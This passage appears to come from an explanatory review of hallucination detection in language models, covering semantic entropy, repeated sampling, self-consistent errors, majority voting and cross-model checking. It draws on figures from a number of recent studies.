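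Depending on the question set, all the samples fell into a single group for 39% to 99% of the questions that the models got wrong, which makes semantic entropy zero. Pawar and colleagues also tried a measure that uses the same similarities without dividing the answers into groups. It scored 0.75 on summaries of financial texts, compared with 0.49 for standard semantic entropy, and 0.77 on handwritten cheques, compared with 0.50. The samples evidently differed in useful ways that the grouping had hidden.

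On finance and law questions from AA-Omniscience, however, the ungrouped measure scored only 0.54. Poor grouping therefore isn't the only problem, because some wrong answers don't vary when the prompt is repeated.

Faulty marking can make a good detector look useless. Mittal and Mittal also ran their four detectors on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and got scores between 0.46 and 0.59. The marking program had judged about 60% of the answers correct, but models of this size usually get less than 30% right, so it was apparently accepting many wrong answers. Bera and colleagues also marked answers by similarity to a reference, and they acknowledge that this can miss subtle errors.

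Mittal and Mittal's TriviaQA scores are also uncertain. Their Llama model got only 12 of 200 questions right and their Qwen model only 5, so each AUROC is based on comparing the wrong answers with very few right ones. Llama's score of 0.69 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.86. Phillips and colleagues got 0.88 with the same Llama model and question set, and the model's accuracy was not so low in their test. Chance could therefore explain why simple word overlap beat semantic entropy on Llama in Mittal and Mittal's test, by 0.84 to 0.69.

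The type of question also matters. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* reports that semantic entropy scored 0.77 on one set of arithmetic problems and 0.53 on another. Yes-or-no questions are especially difficult because they have only two possible answers, so a model that guesses at random will agree with itself half the time. Even Bera and colleagues' combined detector, which uses 31 measures, scored only 0.54 on these questions.

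Bera and colleagues report a score of 0.81 for that detector across all seven sets. But when they trained and tested it on each set separately, its best score was 0.75. Error rates ranged from 27% to 85% between the sets, so the detector may have reached 0.81 partly by recognising which set a question came from. That wouldn't help someone with only one kind of question.

In Cherif's tests of very small models, semantic entropy was higher for right answers than for wrong ones, the reverse of what the method assumes. Simple agreement scored 0.64, and asking the model to assess its own answer scored 0.69.

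A good AUROC doesn't guarantee a good threshold either. Phillips and colleagues chose thresholds that should have kept the error rate among accepted answers below a target. When Ministral 8B answered biomedical questions, the actual error rate stayed well above the strictest targets. If many wrong answers have entropy at or near zero, as the right ones do, no threshold can separate the two. Anyone using one of these detectors should first test it on their own questions with known answers.

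### Number of samples and cost

Comparing two samples misses many errors because a model may give the same wrong answer often, though not always, so both samples can match. The table shows how often every sample would contain the model's most likely answer.

| Probability of the favourite answer | 2 samples | 5 samples | 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 49% | 17% | 3% |
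| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

If a model's most likely answer is wrong and has a probability of 70%, two samples will both give it about half the time, but ten samples will almost never all match. However, requiring ten matching answers would also reject a correct answer that has a probability of 90% about two times in three. With more samples, it therefore makes sense to allow a few answers that differ or to use entropy.

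The first few samples provide most of the benefit. When Manakul and colleagues used 4 samples instead of 20, the correlation between SelfCheckGPT's scores and human ratings of whole passages fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. Pawar and colleagues tried between 3 and 20 samples and got the best average results with 10, though the best number differed between question sets.

Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much compute as generating one, and comparing them takes more. If all ten answers differ, grouping them by mutual entailment means checking 45 pairs in both directions. SelfCheckGPT's prompting method checks each sentence against each sample, which takes about 160 checks for a typical passage of eight sentences and 20 samples. Bera and colleagues' full method makes 28 to 30 requests per question and scored 0.81, while a five-request version scored 0.78.

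Repeating a prompt costs more with a reasoning model because the model works through the question again each time. Kalai and colleagues spent $2,778.56 on their experiment. If that covers the ordinary test and the four versions with a stated scoring rule, it cost about three cents per question to get two answers and compare them. That is cheap for checking one important fact but expensive for a service that answers millions of questions a day, so a sensible compromise is to repeat only the questions on which a mistake would do harm.

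### Temperature and fresh conversations

Repeated samples can reveal uncertainty only if the settings let them differ. In the earlier example of the conference city, two samples name the same place 65% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 46% at 1 and 37% at 2. Changing the temperature doesn't change the information the model has about the conference. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence at a low temperature, and it means very little at zero.

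Pesaranghader and Li point out that too much randomness causes the opposite problem, making a model look uncertain about things it knows. No single temperature was best in Pawar and colleagues' tests. On a set of ambiguous questions, one of their combined detectors did best at a temperature of 0.5, where it scored 0.70, compared with 0.46 at 1.2. On questions that require several facts, it did best at 1.2. People who use a chatbot's app usually can't change the temperature, but the default is often good enough. Kalai and colleagues used default settings for their two-answer check.

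Each request should start in a new conversation, with any feature that carries over information from earlier chats turned off. If a user asks again in the same chat, the model may repeat its first answer because it is in the context, or change it because the repeated question sounds like a complaint. In both cases, the samples are no longer independent.

The model, reasoning effort, search setting and, where possible, the host should also stay the same. Otherwise, two answers may differ because different systems produced them.

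Rewording the question is a useful additional test. Pesaranghader and Li give the example of a model that puts a company's profit at $3.7 billion when asked about "Q2 2024" and at $4.1 billion when asked about "the second quarter of 2024". Repeating either version might have produced the same figure every time. A different answer is evidence of fabrication only if both wordings ask for exactly the same thing.

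### When disagreement is harmless

A question can have several right answers. Pawar and colleagues give the example of a question about the size of a criminal jury, where graders could accept 6, 7, 12 or 15 because the rules vary by jurisdiction. A well-informed model might give a different correct number each time and get a high entropy score. PGGB could cause the same problem, since an abbreviation can have several real meanings.

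Researchers distinguish uncertainty caused by a model's lack of knowledge from uncertainty caused by the question, but semantic entropy combines the two. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), which concerns medical questions, notes that such methods, including self-consistency, get much worse when questions are ambiguous. According to *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), adding a measure of a question's ambiguity makes it easier to predict errors from uncertainty. A user can often avoid the problem by being more specific, for example asking about jurors in a Scottish criminal trial.

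Answers can also differ only in how much detail they give. When Llama 2 answered a question about the launch of BSkyB's digital television service, some samples gave 1 October 1998 and another just 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so Farquhar and colleagues' program put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) describes the same fault with "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century".

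For the GPT-4 biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule would match 1998 with 1 October 1998. But a vague answer can match two precise answers that contradict each other, as 1998 would also match 3 May 1998. Asking for the answer in a fixed form, such as day, month and year, avoids both problems.

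## Wrong answers that a model repeats

When Kalai and colleagues accepted an answer from Claude Opus 4.5 only if a second sample matched it, 37% of the accepted answers were still wrong. Some of those answers probably matched by chance, and a few more samples would have exposed them. Others were probably errors that the model makes nearly every time, and more samples don't help with those. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call these errors self-consistent in *Too Consistent to Detect*.

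### The weak premise

Checking an answer by repeating the prompt relies on the model's wrong answers differing from one run to the next. That is roughly true when a model guesses a birthday, but not when something draws it to one particular wrong answer.

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and all ten samples agree on 54 of those. If the samples also agree on 2 of the 40 questions it gets wrong, 54 of the 56 unanimous answers are right. If they agree on 20 of the 40, only 54 of 74 are right. The table shows the chance that a unanimous answer is right in both cases, for this test and a harder one, assuming the samples always agree on 90% of the questions the model gets right.

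| Questions the model gets right | Samples agree on 5% of its errors | Samples agree on 50% of its errors |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 96% | 73% |
| 20% | 82% | 31% |

Ten matching answers can therefore be strong evidence on one test and worse than a coin toss on another.

### Why errors coincide

The most obvious cause is a misconception common in the training text. If most of the training text about the Great Wall repeats the same mistake, the model gives that mistake a high probability, and it appears in most samples. Tan and colleagues suspect this cause, along with biases from later training, but they tested neither.

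A misleading cue in the question can have the same effect. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", even though they know the story is about Noah. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a model that answers a question wrongly in one wording and correctly in another. Repeating the question in the first wording gives the model the same misleading cue each time.

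In multiple-choice tests, a model may also favour or avoid an option because of its position. Its repeated samples then give the same letter, whatever answer is beside it.

Training can narrow the range of a model's answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from different stages of its training. They drew 16 answers to each prompt and estimated how many were effectively different. The average fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished assistants. On school mathematics problems it was 1.3, so 16 answers were only slightly more varied than a single answer.

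The reasoning version lost 62% of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, on examples written by only two other models. Versions that went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% of theirs. Some of the loss is welcome, because a model's answers also vary less when it makes fewer mistakes. On the school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 56% to 93%. But when a model's answers vary little, its samples will often agree whether or not they are right.

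### Fifteen samples and a greedy answer

Tan and colleagues took each model's greedy answer to a question and drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a wrong greedy answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning as that answer, and as an inconsistent error otherwise. The low temperature makes agreement more likely, so fewer errors would probably have qualified as self-consistent at a temperature of 1.

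They then tested detectors on each kind of error separately, comparing equal numbers of each with the same number of right answers. The table shows the AUROC of semantic entropy on SciQ, a set of science questions, and on TriviaQA.

| Model | SciQ, inconsistent errors | SciQ, self-consistent errors | TriviaQA, inconsistent errors | TriviaQA, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
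| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.45 |

Semantic entropy was very good at finding inconsistent errors and no better than guessing at finding self-consistent ones. This partly follows from the definition, because samples that all mean the same thing have zero entropy, whether they are right or wrong.

The other detectors didn't compare samples, but they also did worse on self-consistent errors. Asking Llama whether its own SciQ answer was true scored 0.76 on inconsistent errors and 0.63 on self-consistent ones. A classifier trained on Llama's internal activity fell from 0.92 to 0.79, so that activity still held some evidence of the self-consistent errors, but a customer who sees only the text can't use it.

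Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of their errors. In an invented example, a small model makes 30 inconsistent and 10 self-consistent errors in 100 questions, and a large one makes 10 of each, so the self-consistent share rises from a quarter to a half. All nine models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current models.

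How often a model repeats a wrong answer depends on the test and on what counts as the same answer. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) counts only identical outputs, and reports that Llama 3 8B gave the same output in all ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations on a reading-comprehension test. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers more loosely and found that all the samples matched for a much larger share of wrong answers.

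Token probabilities can catch some of these repeated wrong answers. Pawar and colleagues looked at cases where all the samples fell into one group. On six of seven question sets, the probabilities typically indicated less certainty for wrong answers than for right ones. But for between 21% and 56% of the wrong answers, they indicated more certainty than for a typical right answer.

### GPT-4.1 on hard science questions

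*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tests how well agreement among a model's answers predicts a right answer. Its 265,000 samples came from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who sent questions from GPQA Diamond and the AIME mathematics exam to GPT-4.1 and its smaller mini and nano versions, 50 times each at a temperature of 1. Agreement is the share of the 50 samples that gave the most common answer.

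In all 12 combinations of model, prompt and test, the majority answer was more likely to be correct when agreement was higher, but the link was weak, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. It was weakest for GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, on GPQA.

The table shows results on GPQA. The last column is calculated from the others and could be off by about four points.

| Model | Majority answer right | Results with at least 80% agreement | Right when agreement was at least 80% | Right when agreement was lower |
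|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 64% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 59% | 72% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% | 35% |

When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. High agreement raised the chance of a right answer only from 48% to 52%, because the samples agreed on most questions, including many that GPT-4.1 got wrong. On the same questions, telling mini to reason step by step cut the error rate among its high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%.

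Many of these errors came back when someone else asked. For 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 gave a confidently wrong answer to every participant who tried the question, although they had written their own prompts. (On average, only two or three people tried each one.)

The data have serious limits. Participants didn't log the exact model versions or dates, and they may have shared code. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and the main experiment included no models trained to reason. Some GPQA questions also appear to be ambiguous or to have the wrong official answer, so a few of the answers marked wrong may not be errors.

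Ding repeated part of the work with logged versions, using 48 questions and 20 samples of each. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than mini's did, 89% against 82% on average, but both models got 48% right. A small test of newer Claude models had similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 had an average agreement of 94%, and 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more accurate overall, and 20% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. The Claude figures are rough because the test used only 48 questions and ten samples of each.

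### Shuffling the options and rewording the question

Ding reordered the four answers to 48 GPQA questions and sampled again to find out how much of the agreement came from the position of the options. Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. With so few questions, chance could explain part of both drops. But mini's majority answer stayed the same across orders for only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's for 56%. In any order, both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if they chose each option equally often.

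Repeating a multiple-choice question with the options in their original order can't reveal this problem. Shuffling the options takes no more effort, so it is the better check.

For other questions, the equivalent is to change the wording. Kim and colleagues wrote 30 versions of each question, none with extra hints, and also varied the instructions and sampling settings. If any version produced the right answer, they called the original error a semantic illusion. If none did and the model never expressed doubt, they called it a confabulation. (Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for something else, a wrong answer that varies arbitrarily.)

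Even for semantic illusions, only 17% of a typical question's rewordings got the right answer from a Gemma model, and 13% from a Llama model. If each rewording has an independent 15% chance of success, ten will produce at least one right answer about 80% of the time. A user wouldn't know which answer was right but would see that the answers differed. About ten rewordings were also enough to sort most errors reliably into the two kinds. When an error persists across all of them, the user probably needs information from outside the model.

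Kim and colleagues also re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations. The detectors flagged replies that expressed uncertainty more often than confident errors. A detector's published score may therefore come partly from flagging replies that already told the reader they were uncertain.

### When voting makes things worse

Many systems sample several answers from a model and return the most common one. This can turn a frequent error into a near-certain one. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, a vote over many samples will almost always return that wrong answer.

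In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples for each GPQA Diamond question to measure how often this happens. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5 7B and 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. Overall accuracy still rose, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because voting helped a great deal on a few questions.

Agreement did not reliably predict when voting would help. On the questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's majority answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's only 28.6%. Llama did worse on these questions than on those with its lowest agreement, although higher agreement usually goes with higher accuracy. But Llama was barely better than guessing on this four-option test, so the result may not apply to models that know more of the material.

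### A loaded die

A model might repeat a wrong answer because it has a fixed tendency to give that answer to that question, like a die loaded towards one face. Something else might also link the samples, such as the prompt wording used in one batch. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the repetition the fixed tendency explains.

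For each question, they used some batches of samples to estimate how often the model gave each answer. They then simulated independent draws with those probabilities. They compared the simulated agreement with the real agreement in a batch they had left out, looking only at cases where the majority answer was wrong.

In Ding's GPT-4.1 data, the simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. In ten new tests of open-weight Qwen and Gemma models, it reproduced nearly all of it. The gap may come from the prompts, because Ding's participants each wrote their own while the new tests used a fixed procedure. It could also reflect a real difference between the model families. Zhang and colleagues can't separate the two explanations.

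If a model is biased toward a wrong answer, sampling it more often only measures the bias more precisely. A wrong answer with a probability of 70% will appear about 7 times in 10 samples and about 700 times in 1,000. Zhang and colleagues' analysis doesn't explain where the bias comes from, though a general bias toward one letter accounts for little of it. When they replaced the separate biases for each question with one average for the whole test, the simulation reproduced far less agreement.

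### Reasoning and the collision index

Reasoning models usually also differ from other models in their training, so it is hard to tell whether reasoning itself affects repeated errors. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) avoided this problem by using two Qwen3 models, each of which can answer with or without reasoning using the same weights. Each model answered every question eight times in each mode.

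The collision index is the chance that two wrong samples, drawn at random from those for one question, give the same answer. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, then

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

If six samples are wrong, with four giving 12 and two giving 15, the index is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or 0.47. It would be 1 if all six gave the same answer and 0 if all six gave different answers. The table shows the average index without reasoning, then with it.

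| Question set | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 |
| AMC (mathematics) | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 |

Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of ten rises would be 1 in 1,024, but they aren't fully independent because they share models and questions.

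The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, so the two averages cover different questions. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions left.

This doesn't make voting less useful overall, because reasoning also makes the spread of errors matter less often. The spread affects a vote mainly when fewer than half of the samples are right, which was true of 37% of problems on average without reasoning and 14% with it. On MATH-500, a vote over eight samples eliminated about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Someone who turns reasoning on should therefore see fewer wrong answers, but repeating a question will expose a smaller share of those that remain.

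The Olmo 3 results need not contradict this, because Karouzos and colleagues measured the variety of all answers, while the collision index covers only wrong ones. Turning reasoning off did not restore the overall variety that training had removed from the models' answers, but on mathematics the researchers saw signs that wrong answers became more varied.

### Errors that follow from earlier errors

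In a long answer, one fabrication can make the next more consistent, because the model fits it to what it has already written. If it invents a university for someone, the next sentence may name a matching city and professor. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that semantic entropy, which is used to detect fabrications by measuring how much a model's answers vary in meaning, was 28–34% lower on fabrications that directly followed another one than on the first in a series. These follow-on fabrications were nearly four times as common, so most fabrications were of the kind the method detects less well.

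The same work reports that errors increase faster within an answer as models get larger. On one set of open-ended questions, the smallest Qwen3 model's error rate rose by a relative 14% from the start of its answers to the end, from 63% to roughly 72%. The largest model's rate rose by a relative 153%, from 11% to roughly 28%, so it was still much more accurate throughout. The title is misleading if readers take it to mean that larger models make more errors.

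The experiments used open models of up to 32 billion parameters, without reasoning, and a Claude model with web search judged most of the claims. Despite these limits, the results are another reason to use a new conversation to check each claim in a long answer.

### What agreement is still worth

A model's answers are usually more likely to be correct when they agree more with each other. The relationship was positive in all 12 of Ding's combinations. In Althoubi's tests of the two Qwen3 models, agreement predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.96. Althoubi also tried weighting votes by other signs of confidence, such as token probabilities and answer length. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and question set was significantly better than a plain majority vote.

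Agreement can also save money. Ding simulated a program that stops sampling once the answers clearly agree. It needed about 20 samples per question instead of 50, without making more errors. The program uses agreement to decide when more samples would be wasted, and this works even when the answer is wrong.

Disagreement between answers is a more useful signal than agreement, which doesn't prove whether the answers are right. If a question has only one right answer, two different answers prove that at least one is wrong. For every version of GPT-4.1 in Ding's GPQA results, the majority answer was wrong about two thirds of the time when agreement was below 80%.

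The difference remains on easy questions. Suppose a model gets 95% of them right, and its samples all agree on 90% of the questions it gets right and half of those it gets wrong. The chance of an error is then about 3% when the samples all agree and about 21% when they don't, compared with 5% overall.

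## Checking one model with another

When a model gives the same wrong answer every time, asking a second model might expose the error, while taking more samples from the first won't. The second model was trained with different examples and rewards, and usually on somewhat different text, so it may not make the same mistakes. If one model always gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War and another always gives 1941, anyone who asks both will learn that at least one is wrong.

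Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this idea on five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They looked at the 5% of cases in which a model's own samples agreed most. In these cases, the other models' answers differed more from the wrong answers than from the right ones, so comparing models gave information about correctness that repeatedly sampling one model did not.

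They then compared drawing ten samples from one model with drawing two from each of the five models. On average across the models, the mixed samples were better for identifying wrong answers on all ten tasks. The AUROC rose by 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions each require several facts. On SimpleQA, mixing raised GPT-4o's AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's only from 0.53 to 0.58, which is not much better than guessing. Disagreement was least informative on news summaries, because two good summaries of the same article can differ greatly.

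### A second model's surprise

Generating answers from several models is expensive. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, describe a cheaper check in which the second model only reads. A program gives it the question and the first model's answer, and records the probability that the second model would have given to each token of that answer. If the answer has T tokens and p₂ stands for the second model's probabilities, its surprise is

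exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln p₂(wₜ | question, w₁ … wₜ₋₁))

If the checking model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the surprise is 1/√0.72, or about 1.2. If it gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the surprise is 1/√0.01, or 10. In an example from Gorbett and Jana, Llama 3 8B confidently dated the American entry into World War II to 1942. Qwen2.5 7B gave "1942" a low probability, and the high surprise flagged the error.

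On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the second model's surprise had a mean AUROC of 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's uncertainty about its own tokens. But on trivia questions without a supporting passage, the first model's uncertainty did slightly better, scoring 0.78 against 0.75.

The next table compares four checks, using only pairs in which the second model was over five percentage points more accurate than the first.

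| Check (mean AUROC) | MMLU | Trivia with a passage | Trivia without | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model's surprise | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Asking the second model if the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Comparing the two models' answers | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Semantic entropy, first model only | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Asking a second model the original question and comparing the two answers was the best check, or nearly the best, on every test, and it doesn't require token probabilities. Asking the second model whether the first one's answer was right barely worked. A person with two chatbots is therefore better off asking the second one the original question without showing it the first answer.

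In one pair, the first model got 37% of the school mathematics problems right and the second got 90%. Anyone with access to both would do better to use the second, so the 0.90 on this task is less impressive than it looks.

All of these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the second model was always at least as accurate as the first. When Qwen2.5 7B checked Mistral 7B on trivia questions, where the two were almost equally accurate, its surprise had an AUROC of only 0.42, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own uncertainty. Gorbett and Jana suggest that a second model stops being useful when it has the same knowledge gaps as the first.

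### The arithmetic of false agreement

Two models that accept the same false claim raise no alarm. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement. If the two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of all false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate of false agreement is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap we would expect if the errors were independent. The second is the extra overlap that arises because the models tend to make mistakes on the same claims.

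Suppose one model accepts 5% of false claims and a second model, used to check it, accepts 10%. Given 1,000 false claims, the first model accepts 50. If the two models' errors are independent, the second model also accepts 5 of those 50 and rejects the other 45, so the check exposes 90% of the first model's errors. That share falls quickly if the models tend to accept the same false claims.

| Correlation ρ | False agreement | Better model's errors exposed |
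|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 56% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 43% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 5% | 0% |

Even a correlation of 0.26 between two models' errors makes false agreement more than four times as common as it would be if the errors were independent. The accuracy of both models isn't enough to predict how well one will check the other, because with the same two error rates, the check could expose 90% of the errors or none.

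### How often wrong models agree

The formula applies to true-or-false judgments, where two models that are both wrong must agree. With more possible answers, they can be wrong in different ways, and their disagreement then reveals an error.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using two multiple-choice leaderboards that together cover more than 350 models. On Helm, run by Stanford University, pairs of models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

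Other things being equal, models from the same company made the same errors somewhat more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the other leaderboard. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they had different developers and architectures. So as models improve and make fewer errors, a second model may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

Even models from different companies can make the same errors. On Helm, a Google model and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two.

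### Models from different families

A common precaution is to choose a checker from another model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by having 15 open-weight models from five families judge claims in five data sets. To compare families, they used probes, small classifiers that derive a verdict from a model's internal activity.

With one type of probe, errors had an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. False agreement was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% of false claims compared with 9.8%. With another type of probe, the correlation was also lower for pairs from different families (0.35 compared with 0.42), but false agreement was slightly higher (8.9% compared with 8.4%). The rate of false agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%.

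This is partly because two of the families had only one model each. Those models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. But leaving them out changed little. False agreement still fell by about a percentage point with the first type of probe, and with the second it was 8.4% both within and between families.

A checker's accuracy can matter more than its model family. Suppose the model being checked accepts 10% of false claims. If a checker from the same family accepts 5%, and the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.36, the formula predicts that both will accept 2.9% of false claims. If a checker from another family accepts 10%, with a correlation of 0.26, both will accept 3.3%, so the checker from the same family is the better choice even though its errors are more similar.

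Chatbot users can't read the model's internal activity, so these percentages don't apply directly to the answers they see. The correlations probably apply at least roughly, because errors in the models' yes-or-no answers had an average correlation of 0.25, close to the 0.28 for the probes' errors.

### A claim and its opposite

Calculating false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of it without that information. They give both models two claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims has contradicted itself. If both models accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false one.

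Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, contradicting themselves. The check therefore shows a false agreement rate of at least 6%, while the real rate is 10%. It misses the other 4 pairs because both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, which is as consistent as a correct pair of verdicts.

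Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say yes too readily and found that the check exposed 30% to 78% of the false agreement in the models' answers, depending on the data set. The check is least useful for models trained to be consistent, because their shared errors rarely include a contradiction.

The two claims also have to be exact opposites. "Smaller" and "larger" are not, because both claims would be false if the two numbers were equal. The safest opposite of "The company made a profit in 2024" is "The company did not make a profit in 2024", since "The company made a loss" leaves out breaking even.

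### Votes and panels

A vote among several models can be less accurate than the best single model. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, without web access. The most common answer was right on 84.3% of them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but it was impossible to tell from the votes which one. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

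Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's disappointing result to these shared errors. Unequal quality probably contributed too, because the two weakest models got fewer than 60% of the questions right and their votes counted as much as Gemini's. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models and scored about ten points above their average. Voting is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which model is best. But a test with known answers can identify a good model, and asking one model is cheaper than asking 15.

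*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports similar results for nine models from seven developers. In the main test, the models judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people.

| Test | Models | Vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Sentence pairs, main set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
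| Sentence pairs, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better chatbot reply | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Kohli used a formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent votes the panel was worth. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The average correlation between the judges' errors on the main set was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different developers, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Telling the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar and reduced the panel's worth to 1.9 votes.

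When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with 37% when at least one dissented, so agreement was some evidence that they were right. But independent judges of the same quality would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer.

Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, and a judge that disagreed with the human majority may have had a defensible reading. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, since the test with chatbot replies had definite answers and the panel was worth only 2.0 votes there. Models' rough numerical estimates can be even more alike. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that 30 answers from different small models were worth about 1.65 independent ones.

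### Questions that every model gets wrong

A system that picks one of several models' answers, by vote or any other method, can't be right when all of them are wrong. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, as Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* On the mathematics test MATH-500, all 67 models in Chen's sample failed the same 17 of 330 problems, which would limit such a system to 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%.

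Reaching that ceiling would require knowing which model to trust on each problem. Chen used a different mix of tests to evaluate four programs that choose a model based on the question. None clearly did better than always using the single best model.

Correlations between pairs of models' errors don't determine β, the share of questions that all the models get wrong. Two cases with three models and four questions show this. In the first, all three models are right on the first question, and a different pair is wrong on each of the others. In the second, all three are wrong on the first question, and a different model is wrong on each of the others. In both cases, every model gets two questions wrong and every pair has exactly one error in common, so the pairwise correlations are the same. But β is zero in the first case and 25% in the second. Anyone planning to combine models should count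 the questions that all of them miss.

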